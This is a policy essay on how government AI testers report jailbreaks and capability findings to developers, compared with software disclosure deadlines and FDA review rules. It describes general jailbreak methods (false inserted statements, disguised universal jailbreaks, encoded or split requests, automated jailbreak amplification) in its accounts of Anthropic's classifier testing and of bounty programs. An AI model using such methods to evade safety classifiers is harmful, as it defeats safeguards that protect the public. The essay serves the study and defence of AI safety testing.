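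Anthropic published its account on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that tries to spot and block jailbreaks. Testers from both governments examined several versions of the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released, and they kept access to later versions.

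Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. It also shared documents on how the safeguards worked and on weaknesses it knew about. The testers could see the classifiers' scores for each attempt, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to success. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases.

Anthropic listed five kinds of discovery, and its responses varied widely. It had patched weaknesses that let false statements inserted into a conversation mislead the classifiers. It restructured its safeguards after receiving a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, because it wanted to address the whole class of attack rather than the one example. It improved detection in response to attacks that used codes and attacks that broke a request into harmless-looking pieces. The testers had also recently built an automated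 system that improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal. Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, which suggests that this work was unfinished.

These examples show why a single repair deadline would be awkward. A patch might take a day or two, whereas redesigning the safeguards could take weeks or months. The redesign is more useful because it also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet, but a developer facing a short deadline might choose the patch. Perhaps it could patch before release and redesign afterwards, but Anthropic did not say in what order it worked.

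Anthropic gave no dates for the reports or the repairs. It wrote that the testers had found vulnerabilities "both before and after deployment" but didn't specify which were which. Readers therefore can't judge how well the test window worked, because they can't tell which flaws were found and fixed before release and which were in models the public was already using. Anthropic also didn't mention rejecting any findings. It may not have disagreed with any, although that would be surprising over a year of work by three teams.

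The British institute and CAISI each published a note on these collaborations that referred readers to the companies for the details. The companies that received the findings therefore also decided how to describe them in the most detailed public reports.

### Whose words the public reads

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and testing. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that the American and British institutes jointly tested the model before release, and that METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, assessed it independently. The sentence on the government test gives no results. The institutes published those in their own report four weeks after the launch.

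By 2026 it had become harder to match a developer's summary with a tester's report. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released that year, OpenAI refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The external testers could have been a government institute, a private contractor or both. Henry de Zoete, director of the British institute, said in September that it had tested Astra before release (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). From these two statements, the public can tell that the institute tested the model and that OpenAI repaired some jailbreaks, but not whether the institute found any of them.

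OpenAI also wrote that it had checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This is useful because a developer can use a report on one model to protect the next. Even a finding that arrives too late for one launch has some value if the developer keeps it and tests for it again.

The British institute did not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out at about the same time, before its release. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not received the model.

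METR has been more open than the government testers about the terms on which it publishes. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it said that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. It added that the approval requirement did not apply to the other reports on its website. A developer with a right to review a draft can point out errors and ask the tester to remove trade secrets, but the tester decides what to publish, whereas a developer with a right of approval can stop publication. Neither right has to affect what the tester tells the developer privately, but readers who know which one applied can judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

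NIST wrote that Anthropic had received the findings of the 2024 Sonnet test before release, but did not say whether the company could ask for changes to the published version. The unflattering results on jailbreaks suggest that Anthropic either had no veto or chose not to use it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders can't reliably verify what leading AI companies claim about safety and security, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts. A government tester that has seen both the finding and the repair is well placed to verify such claims for the public, if the government lets it publish.

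### The June 2026 limits on CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction was to pause the reports while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The administration had finished designing the order's testing framework by August, but in November the Associated Press was still describing publication as stopped.

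Despite the pause, NIST published another assessment on 23 July, six weeks after the *Journal*'s story. The American and British testers wrote *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) together. Like CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, it covers a Chinese competitor's model. It includes results from ExploitBench, a test in which a model is told about a software flaw and must develop a complete attack that uses it. The two assessments are consistent with a policy that lets CAISI publish on Chinese models but not American ones, though two examples don't establish that such a policy exists.

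Such a policy would make political sense. In his June letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, Senator Budd praised the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. He cited its evaluation, published on 1 May, of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its earlier work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which he thought helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. But he also argued more broadly that open findings help independent researchers.

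The reported instruction concerned disclosure, and nothing suggests that it stopped CAISI from reporting findings privately to developers. But it could make those private reports less effective. A developer that knows a tester will publish in a month has a reason to fix the flaw first, so that the published version can mention the fix. If the tester can't publish and the developer doesn't respond, the tester can only ask again or take the matter to another part of the government.

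Protecting the classified cyber benchmark could justify withholding some detailed reports, but hardly all of them. The joint report on Sonnet showed in 2024 that testers could publish scores and general conclusions while withholding sensitive results.

CAISI was in a weak position to resist. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* discusses the publishing halt alongside the White House's removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days after he became head of the center. The article attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. CAISI's testers had seen how quickly their own leadership could change, and they would have to tell a company that its model was dangerous or tell the White House that it was not.

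### The US-first request of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Koopman's article in City AM the next day adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

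Anthropic appears to have complied. It told Koopman that access to Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to US organisations and that it was working with the US government to bring in more partners at home and abroad. This explanation fits the White House's request, but Anthropic did not say that the request was the reason. OpenAI's Astra reached the British institute before its release. That doesn't contradict the official's account, because OpenAI could have given the model to American testers before the British ones.

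The order of testing affects when findings arrive. Suppose a developer gives American testers access 30 days before it plans to release a model, and they take 20 days. If the British institute tests second, it has ten days, which is enough for its automated tests but probably not for the expert work that tends to produce the most serious findings. If it finds something, the developer has almost no time to respond. Testing at the same time, as the two institutes did with Sonnet, avoids this delay and lets each team catch what the other misses.

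Washington's reasoning has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in American government systems, officials will want to fix them before more people have the model, and each additional tester adds to the risk of a leak. But the British institute is a long-standing partner that had already handled unreleased American models for more than two years. The request also cut off a source of information for the US, which had been receiving British test results since 2024.

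On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give the British institute early access. Reuters relayed the report, which The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented by then. The reversal came 17 days after the first press report. No public document recorded the request or its withdrawal, so a developer planning a launch that autumn had to rely on what officials told it privately.

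According to the same Reuters story, Trump's AI task force had announced on 9 October that developers must tell the government about security incidents involving their models. The government has not announced a matching duty for its own testers to report their findings to developers.

### Findings that leave no public record

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public can follow what happened to a finding in only a few of them. Those few are unlikely to be typical, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to write about in 2025, and a company has good reason to choose the ones it fixed. A finding that the developer disputed or ignored would embarrass the developer and might also embarrass a tester who depends on the developer for access to the next model, so neither gains much by publishing it. The June 2026 case, which included a CAISI retest of the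 safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is an exception because nobody could have kept the dispute secret once customers had lost access to the models.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to measure how companies respond to outside testers. They identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They found effects on policy for 40 of the 211, with binding action in only one case.

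The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a company counted as responding only if it documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited it to the evaluation. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded. The sample also includes work by academics, who don't meet weekly with a company's engineers when they test its public model. Government testers with an agreement may get a better response than the average.

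However, the study could only count published findings. It leaves out the private reports that CAISI and the British institute send to developers, along with any that the developers rejected. The true rate of response to government testers could therefore be much higher than 14% or close to it, and we can't tell which from the published cases. Testers could answer the question without revealing any jailbreaks by publishing each year how many findings they reported, how many the developers fixed before launch, and how many were still in dispute on the day of release.

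## What deadlines govern the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, and do they suit AI models?

Software security researchers already publish figures of this kind. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in widely used products, keeps a public log of those it reports. The log shows when the team told the vendor (the company or open-source project that has to repair the flaw), when the deadline for a repair expires, and how many days the repair took. The log is part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure that researchers and software companies settled on after long arguments over how long a known flaw may stay secret.

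### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that an attacker can take over a phone with a malformed photo. On 2 March she sends the phone's maker a technical description, perhaps with code that demonstrates the flaw. The maker acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. It then writes a patch, sometimes with her help, and releases it to users. The two sides agree to keep the finding between themselves until publication, a period called an embargo. She then publishes the details so that defenders can check their own systems and other researchers can look for similar flaws.

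If the vendor stops answering, the researcher can publish after giving notice, or ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such cases since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and then try to reach the vendor. They count 45 days from their first attempt at contact, so a vendor gains no time by ignoring them.

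Vendors sometimes reply that a reported flaw isn't real or isn't worth fixing. CERT/CC doesn't need to resolve the disagreement before it publishes. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it posts the vendor's own statement even if the vendor disagrees with its assessment. When a vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the technical details with the label "WontFix" and its own comments on the vendor's reasoning. If the vendor is right that the bug is harmless, keeping it secret protects nobody. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that this practice has significantly improved how carefully vendors assess its reports, and that disagreements about severity are rare.

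### The deadlines now in force

CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule in October of that year and has not changed the number since. At the time, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that the delay "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. CERT/CC argues in its current policy that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help.

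Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors twice as long and then adds time for users. In the phone example, the vendor would have until 31 May to release a patch. If it released one on 18 April, day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77, giving users 30 days to install the update. If the vendor needed slightly longer than 90 days, it could ask for up to 14 more, and Project Zero would then publish on day 120. If no patch was on the way, Project Zero would publish on 31 May. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

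The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines, but for a different kind of report. Manufacturers must tell a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Under the Act's timetable, this duty began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other requirements follow in December 2027.

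| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First attempt to contact the vendor | 45 days; less if attackers are using the flaw, more if the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system | CERT/CC publishes, patch or no patch |
| Google Project Zero, ordinary flaw | Report to the vendor | 90 days, plus up to 14 if a patch is coming | Publication 30 days after a timely patch, or at the deadline if there is none |
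| Google Project Zero, flaw under attack | Report to the vendor | 7 days, plus up to 3 if a patch is coming | As above |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, flaw under attack | Manufacturer learns of the attacks | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, 14 days after a fix or workaround for the final report | Authorities hold the report; publication is not automatic |

The European deadlines can be so short because a manufacturer can send a warning before repairing anything. A testing agreement could likewise set separate deadlines, giving the tester a day or so to pass on a finding and the developer longer to deal with it.

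These policies also differ in flexibility. CERT/CC negotiates publication dates with vendors. The security company VulnCheck allows 120 days with no extensions, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, and refuses to take part in programs that prohibit publication. Project Zero extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest exception, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that required simultaneous work from many companies to fix.

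### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. Using combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports, they estimated that at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so after the flaw became public as before. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies. A second data set gave consistent results.

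These flaws were not randomly assigned to early or late disclosure, so part of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that gets published early. The study also measured the effect of disclosure itself. A deadline is supposed to influence vendors before disclosure, because they know it is coming, and the effect of that threat could be larger or smaller than the effect the study measured.

Most of the evidence on deadlines themselves comes from the organisations that impose them. Before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors set the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors had missed the deadline on only 95 of Project Zero's 2,131 reports. Since February 2015, when the team introduced the 14-day extension, vendors have patched about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the extension. One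 vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years. According to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, the Zero Day Initiative, another program that reports flaws to vendors, concluded from nine years of its own data that vendors had adapted to deadlines, and it cut its limit from 180 days to 120. Microsoft replied that faster is not always better.

These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and vendors improved their security in other ways over the same years. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put off reports without a deadline to deal with the ones it sends. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing Project Zero's reports sooner and other reports later. Similarly, if only the government's findings carried a deadline, engineers at an AI company would have a reason to fix those first and leave a worse jailbreak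 from a university researcher for later.

Still, the evidence points fairly consistently to faster repairs, and recent figures look similar. According to Google Project Zero's 2026 log, *Reporting Transparency*, vendors had closed 57 reports by 3 November, 54 of them within 90 days, with a median of 42 days. (A vendor can also close a report by declining to fix the flaw.) Six other reports were overdue, and five of those concerned Android or Google's own Pixel phones, so the team lists its employer's late repairs along with everyone else's. Government testers who depend on a developer's goodwill for access might find it harder to publicize that developer's late repairs.

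### More flaws than vendors can repair

In 2026 AI greatly increased the number of flaws to report. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of serious ones in every major operating system and web browser, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations the model to secure their software, at first under confidentiality terms. In May it loosened those terms so that partners could share their findings with outside companies, governments and the public. Without that change, every report might have had to pass through Anthropic.

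According to its log, Project Zero sent Apple 14 reports on a single day, 25 August. Ten weeks later Apple had closed four of them, two after 20 days and two after 62. Project Zero does not record in the log whether AI found these flaws, but any vendor that receives this many reports at once has to choose which to repair first.

CERT/CC and Project Zero have kept their standard deadlines, but AI has made it harder to know whether those deadlines should be longer or shorter. A vendor with hundreds of new reports can argue for more time. But attackers have AI too, and the analyst firm Gartner warned that the time between a patch and an attack based on it has become much shorter. That weakens the case for waiting 30 days after a patch before giving defenders the details.

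Project Zero had already begun a trial in July 2025 of telling the public more about the flaws it reports (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now reveals which vendor and product it concerns and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The trial also covers flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In 2026, US officials focused on which flaws to repair first. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called for "ruthless prioritization". *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that a CISA directive that followed Executive Order 14409 told civilian agencies to put the most exploitable flaws first.

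### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The same order directed the Treasury to set up, within 30 days, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving and prioritizing reports of flaws. GOLD EAGLE is meant to stop companies from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and help distribute patches in order of urgency.

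Reports of flaws then go to vendors through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs and that CISA has used for ordinary disclosure. Gold Eagle adds capacity at the start of this process, for instance by merging reports when several AI systems find the same flaw. CISA has been replacing VINCE with VINCE-NT. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants the agency to act on a report has had to use the new platform since 17 November.

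Neither the order nor the White House announcement sets a deadline for the clearinghouse to report a flaw or for a vendor to fix one. Both deal with software vulnerabilities, so they do not obviously cover a jailbreak. A government test could still uncover software flaws to report to Gold Eagle. For example, if an unreleased model found a flaw in a hospital's database software, the clearinghouse would be a natural place to report it, and the database vendor would need to know before the model's release.

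Reporting depends on companies volunteering what they find, which may be difficult. A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems could attract regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the government also cited when it withheld the White House testing framework. The Act limits companies' liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Wiley Rein's lawyers advised companies to check whether it covers what they plan to send to Gold Eagle.

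The act's original term ended in September 2025, and its protections lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026 and then to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

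In early December the law was therefore still in force but due to expire within days. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Congress was discussing another temporary funding bill, lasting until February or March. Previous bills of this kind also extended the law, so another short extension is plausible.

A lapse of the act would not close Gold Eagle, which the White House says runs on existing powers, but it could make companies more cautious about sharing information. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing so far, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He thought the act's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update.

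For testing agreements, the law matters most when a company warns its competitors about a vulnerability. A government tester doesn't need a company's liability protection to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak, but OpenAI might want that protection before warning Anthropic and Google, because such conversations between competitors can raise antitrust concerns.

### When the government prefers to keep a flaw

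Intelligence agencies don't always want a vendor to repair a flaw, because they may be able to use it to break into a foreign ministry's phones, for example. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor about a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for spying, law enforcement or military use. The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017.

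An agency that discovers a flaw submits it to the process with a recommendation to disclose or withhold. The NSA serves as secretariat and notifies the other agencies within one business day. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If they object, specialists from the agencies have seven business days to look for a compromise, and after that the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

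The board has members from ten parts of the government:

- the Treasury and the Departments of State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce
- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the CIA

The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and the FBI through the Justice Department. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and operations. They also consider the effect on American companies and on relations with allies.

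The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can contest the result, which escalates the dispute to the National Security Council's process. The government aims to tell the vendor about a flaw within seven business days of a decision to disclose it. The board reviews each withheld flaw again every year.

Several features of this process would be useful in AI testing. It sets deadlines at most stages, gives agencies with a defensive mission a vote, and stops any one agency from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely without review by others. But the vendor takes no part and doesn't know about the discussion. Only government officials vote, and nobody outside government can check how they voted. According to the charter, agreements with private companies or foreign partners, including nondisclosure agreements, may also restrict what the government can disclose.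 The nondisclosure terms of an AI testing agreement could therefore restrict disclosure too.

Public figures give little indication of how often agencies keep flaws secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had first come up for review in earlier years. The office did not publish the number withheld.

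This matters for AI because the NSA promotes the disclosure of vulnerabilities but also collects foreign intelligence, which can give it a reason to keep them secret. Under the June order its director decides which models are covered, and the agency helped to form Gold Eagle. In July it issued a guide with CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), on how organisations should receive reports from outsiders. If its testers found a jailbreak that worked on a model used by a hostile government, reporting it to the developer could lose the agency a source of intelligence. No public document applies the equities process to weaknesses in AI models, so it is unclear whether anyone would have to review a decision not to report one.

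CISA dealt with the problem more simply in one of its own programs. When it told federal agencies to accept reports of flaws in their systems, it promised not to pass the flaws it collected to the equities process, according to Bradbury's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. With a similar promise in a testing agreement, a developer would know that findings about its model will not go to officials who might want to keep them secret. The NSA could hardly make that promise about its own tests, which is a reason for CAISI to do the testing where possible.

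### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

People who find jailbreaks without government backing face a more basic problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release.

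They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are resolved. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, but the buttons provide no space to describe a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

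The paper suggests that fear of lawsuits may contribute, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. It gives no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence, which would look the same from outside if staff were too busy to reply. The researchers also have a stake in the matter because they find jailbreaks themselves. Their argument rests mostly on their description of the companies' terms, which is easier to check.

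Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is far more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a nondisclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic. The company set up the program after the US government forced the model offline in June. The paper interprets this as a response to outside pressure, because biological jailbreaks, which are at least as dangerous, remain under the stricter terms.

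Government testers already have a contact at the company, so they don't need to find out where to send a report. Having a contact doesn't set a deadline for the company, though, and the testers may run into the same problems as FAR.AI, which tests models by arrangement, as CAISI does. In Gleave's experience, developers listen but dispute severity, choose their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act on any finding.

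For now, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their nondisclosure agreements and publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks. Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would judge reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, impose a limited embargo, and then help the finder publish. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released an early version of one part of this system, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though developers can still choose not to engage with it.

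### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The clearinghouse proposal covers models that people are already using. The usual deadlines make little sense before release. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak on 20 September and the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners on 1 October. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would fall on 4 November and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on 19 December, so the developer could fix the jailbreak weeks after launch and still meet either one. A useful deadline before release has to be a matter of days or be set by counting back from the launch date.

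The threat of publication, which backs software deadlines, also suits unreleased models less well. Publishing an unpatched software flaw at least lets users switch off the affected feature. An unreleased model has no users to warn, so publication would mainly inform future attackers. The pressure to fix a problem therefore has to come from the release date, which the developer controls. Testers could still follow Project Zero's newer practice by announcing at launch that a serious finding remained open, without describing it. This would give customers some warning while revealing very little to attackers.

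Even after a model's release, publishing a jailbreak in full is riskier than publishing most software flaws. Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw barely helps attackers, because it usually reveals only one step of an attack and they must build the others themselves. A jailbreak can be a complete attack that someone with no technical skill pastes into a chat window. The argument for publishing before a fix exists is therefore weaker for the prompt itself, though it still holds reasonably well for disclosing that the jailbreak exists and how long the developer has known about it.

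On the other hand, developers can often move faster than software vendors. Much of the delay in software comes after the vendor has written a patch, while phone makers add it to their own products and users postpone the update. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, a new filter can protect all of them within minutes, so the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installation are unnecessary. With an open model, however, people keep the copies they have downloaded and the developer can't make them install a fix, so a finding is far more useful before release than after it.

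It is also harder to say when a jailbreak has been fixed. With software, a programmer can usually identify the faulty code and test the correction, although Project Zero has often found incomplete patches. A filter against a jailbreak may block the exact wording in the report but let a paraphrase through. Google says that repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both claims can be true of different jailbreaks. If the agreement required only a "fix" by the deadline, a developer could comply by blocking the reported prompt, so it should also require a retest with new variations of the prompt.

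One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, which also complicates disclosure. Shared flaws have long existed in software, but the two best-known organizations that set disclosure deadlines handle them differently. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. Project Zero by default shares reports only with the vendor, because it has seen wider embargoes lead to leaks and slower patches. AI has only a few leading developers, which makes CERT/CC's approach more manageable. But a tester's agreement with one developer may prevent it from warning the others, and a warning could reveal that an unannounced model exists. The agreement would have to permit warnings in advance, perhaps by letting the tester describe the method without naming the model on which it first worked.

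A dangerous capability fits the comparison worst of all, because a model's skill at breaking into networks may have no fix and may be what customers are paying for. The developer can restrict who uses the model or add safeguards, but the people who run or supply the software it can attack must do much of the useful work. CERT/CC sometimes gives operators of critical infrastructure early warning of a flaw that puts them at risk. Early warning suits a capability finding better than the 90-day rule does, but it must reach these operators and suppliers long enough before release for them to repair their systems.

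## How do regulators of medicines, devices and aircraft report problems and settle disputes before approval?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to deal with problems in a medicine before anyone can buy it. This is closer to what a government does when it tests an unreleased AI model than to the work of software researchers, who mostly report flaws in products that people already use. Over several decades, the FDA has worked out when reviewers must tell a company about a problem, how the company can object, and what happens if nobody decides in time. It publishes these rules, so outsiders can check whether it follows them.

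### Two default rules for one drug

A company that wants to test a new drug in people for the first time sends the FDA an investigational new drug application with its laboratory data and a plan for the trial. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the FDA objects, so the FDA doesn't have to explicitly approve it. The trial also needs approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board, according to *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*, a guide from Advarra, which provides ethics review for trials. Trials of higher-risk medical devices follow a similar 30-day rule.

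When the company applies to sell the drug some years later, the FDA's silence has the opposite effect. The regulations in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* bar anyone from marketing a new drug before the date of approval, so if reviewers miss their deadline, the drug stays off the market until they finish. The FDA approved Ryoncil, a cell therapy from Mesoblast, 58.6 months after Mesoblast applied, according to the agency's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. It had turned the therapy down twice. The agency had the application for about 19 of those months, and Mesoblast spent the other 39 preparing its replies.

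The two defaults make sense because the risks differ. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers under close observation, and doctors can stop it within hours. Once a drug is on sale, millions may take it before anyone notices a rare side effect. Releasing an AI model to a few trusted partners is more like a trial than a sale. A rule that lets the release go ahead unless the tester objects is therefore easier to defend at that stage than at general release, and hardest to defend for an open model, which the developer can't recall.

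### Clinical holds

The FDA can let trials start by default because it can also stop them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one under way. Comments without a hold order are only advisory, so a company always knows whether it has received advice or an order. AI developers have less certainty. Outsiders still don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused the government's private request in June 2026 to limit its forthcoming models.

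FDA staff try to settle a problem with the company before they impose a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, as the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* describes. The director of the review division can impose or lift a hold, according to the FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018), so a particular official is answerable for the decision. The director can give the order by telephone, and the FDA then has up to 30 days to send a written explanation. The FDA can therefore protect patients the same day without rushing the explanation, but the company may wait a month with its trial stopped before it sees the full reasons.

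Once the company has answered every issue in the hold order, the FDA must reply in writing within 30 days. Congress made this a legal duty in 1997 (Federal Register, 1998). For fiscal year 2024, the FDA replied on time in 263 of 288 cases. If the reply is late, the trial stays on hold until the FDA tells the company it may resume. Before a hold, by contrast, a trial may begin if the FDA does not respond.

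### From application to decision

The timetable for approving drugs comes from a bargain with industry. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees toward the cost of review and the FDA commits to performance goals, which the two sides renegotiate every five years. The current goals are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review. (The regulations also set a 180-day review cycle, which the FDA and the company can change by agreement.)

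If the heart drug is a standard application that the FDA receives on 1 February 2027, the schedule looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2027 | The 60-day check ends and the ten-month period begins |
| 16 April 2027 | Last day for a letter on problems found in the initial check, with a timetable for the review |
| Around the middle of the review | FDA staff call the company about significant problems and major safety concerns found so far |
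| 20 November 2027 | Last day for a late-cycle meeting about major deficiencies, if outside advisers will discuss the drug |
| 2 December 2027 | Last day for the outside advisers to meet |
| 2 February 2028 | Goal date for approving the drug or explaining why the FDA can't approve it |

Between these dates, the regulations also require reviewers to make "every reasonable effort" to report easily correctable deficiencies promptly after discovering them, so that the company can fix them during the review. A missing record from a drug factory could be one such deficiency. Reviewers ordinarily leave major scientific problems for the final letter, because senior staff have to consider the whole application before they take a position. Even so, the company should at least hear about serious concerns by the mid-cycle call.

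AI testers would have good reason to reverse that order and report a jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen before a small error in their paperwork. The FDA can wait until it is sure about a major problem because nobody can sell the drug in the meantime. But an AI tester whose access ends at launch could spend the whole test window making sure.

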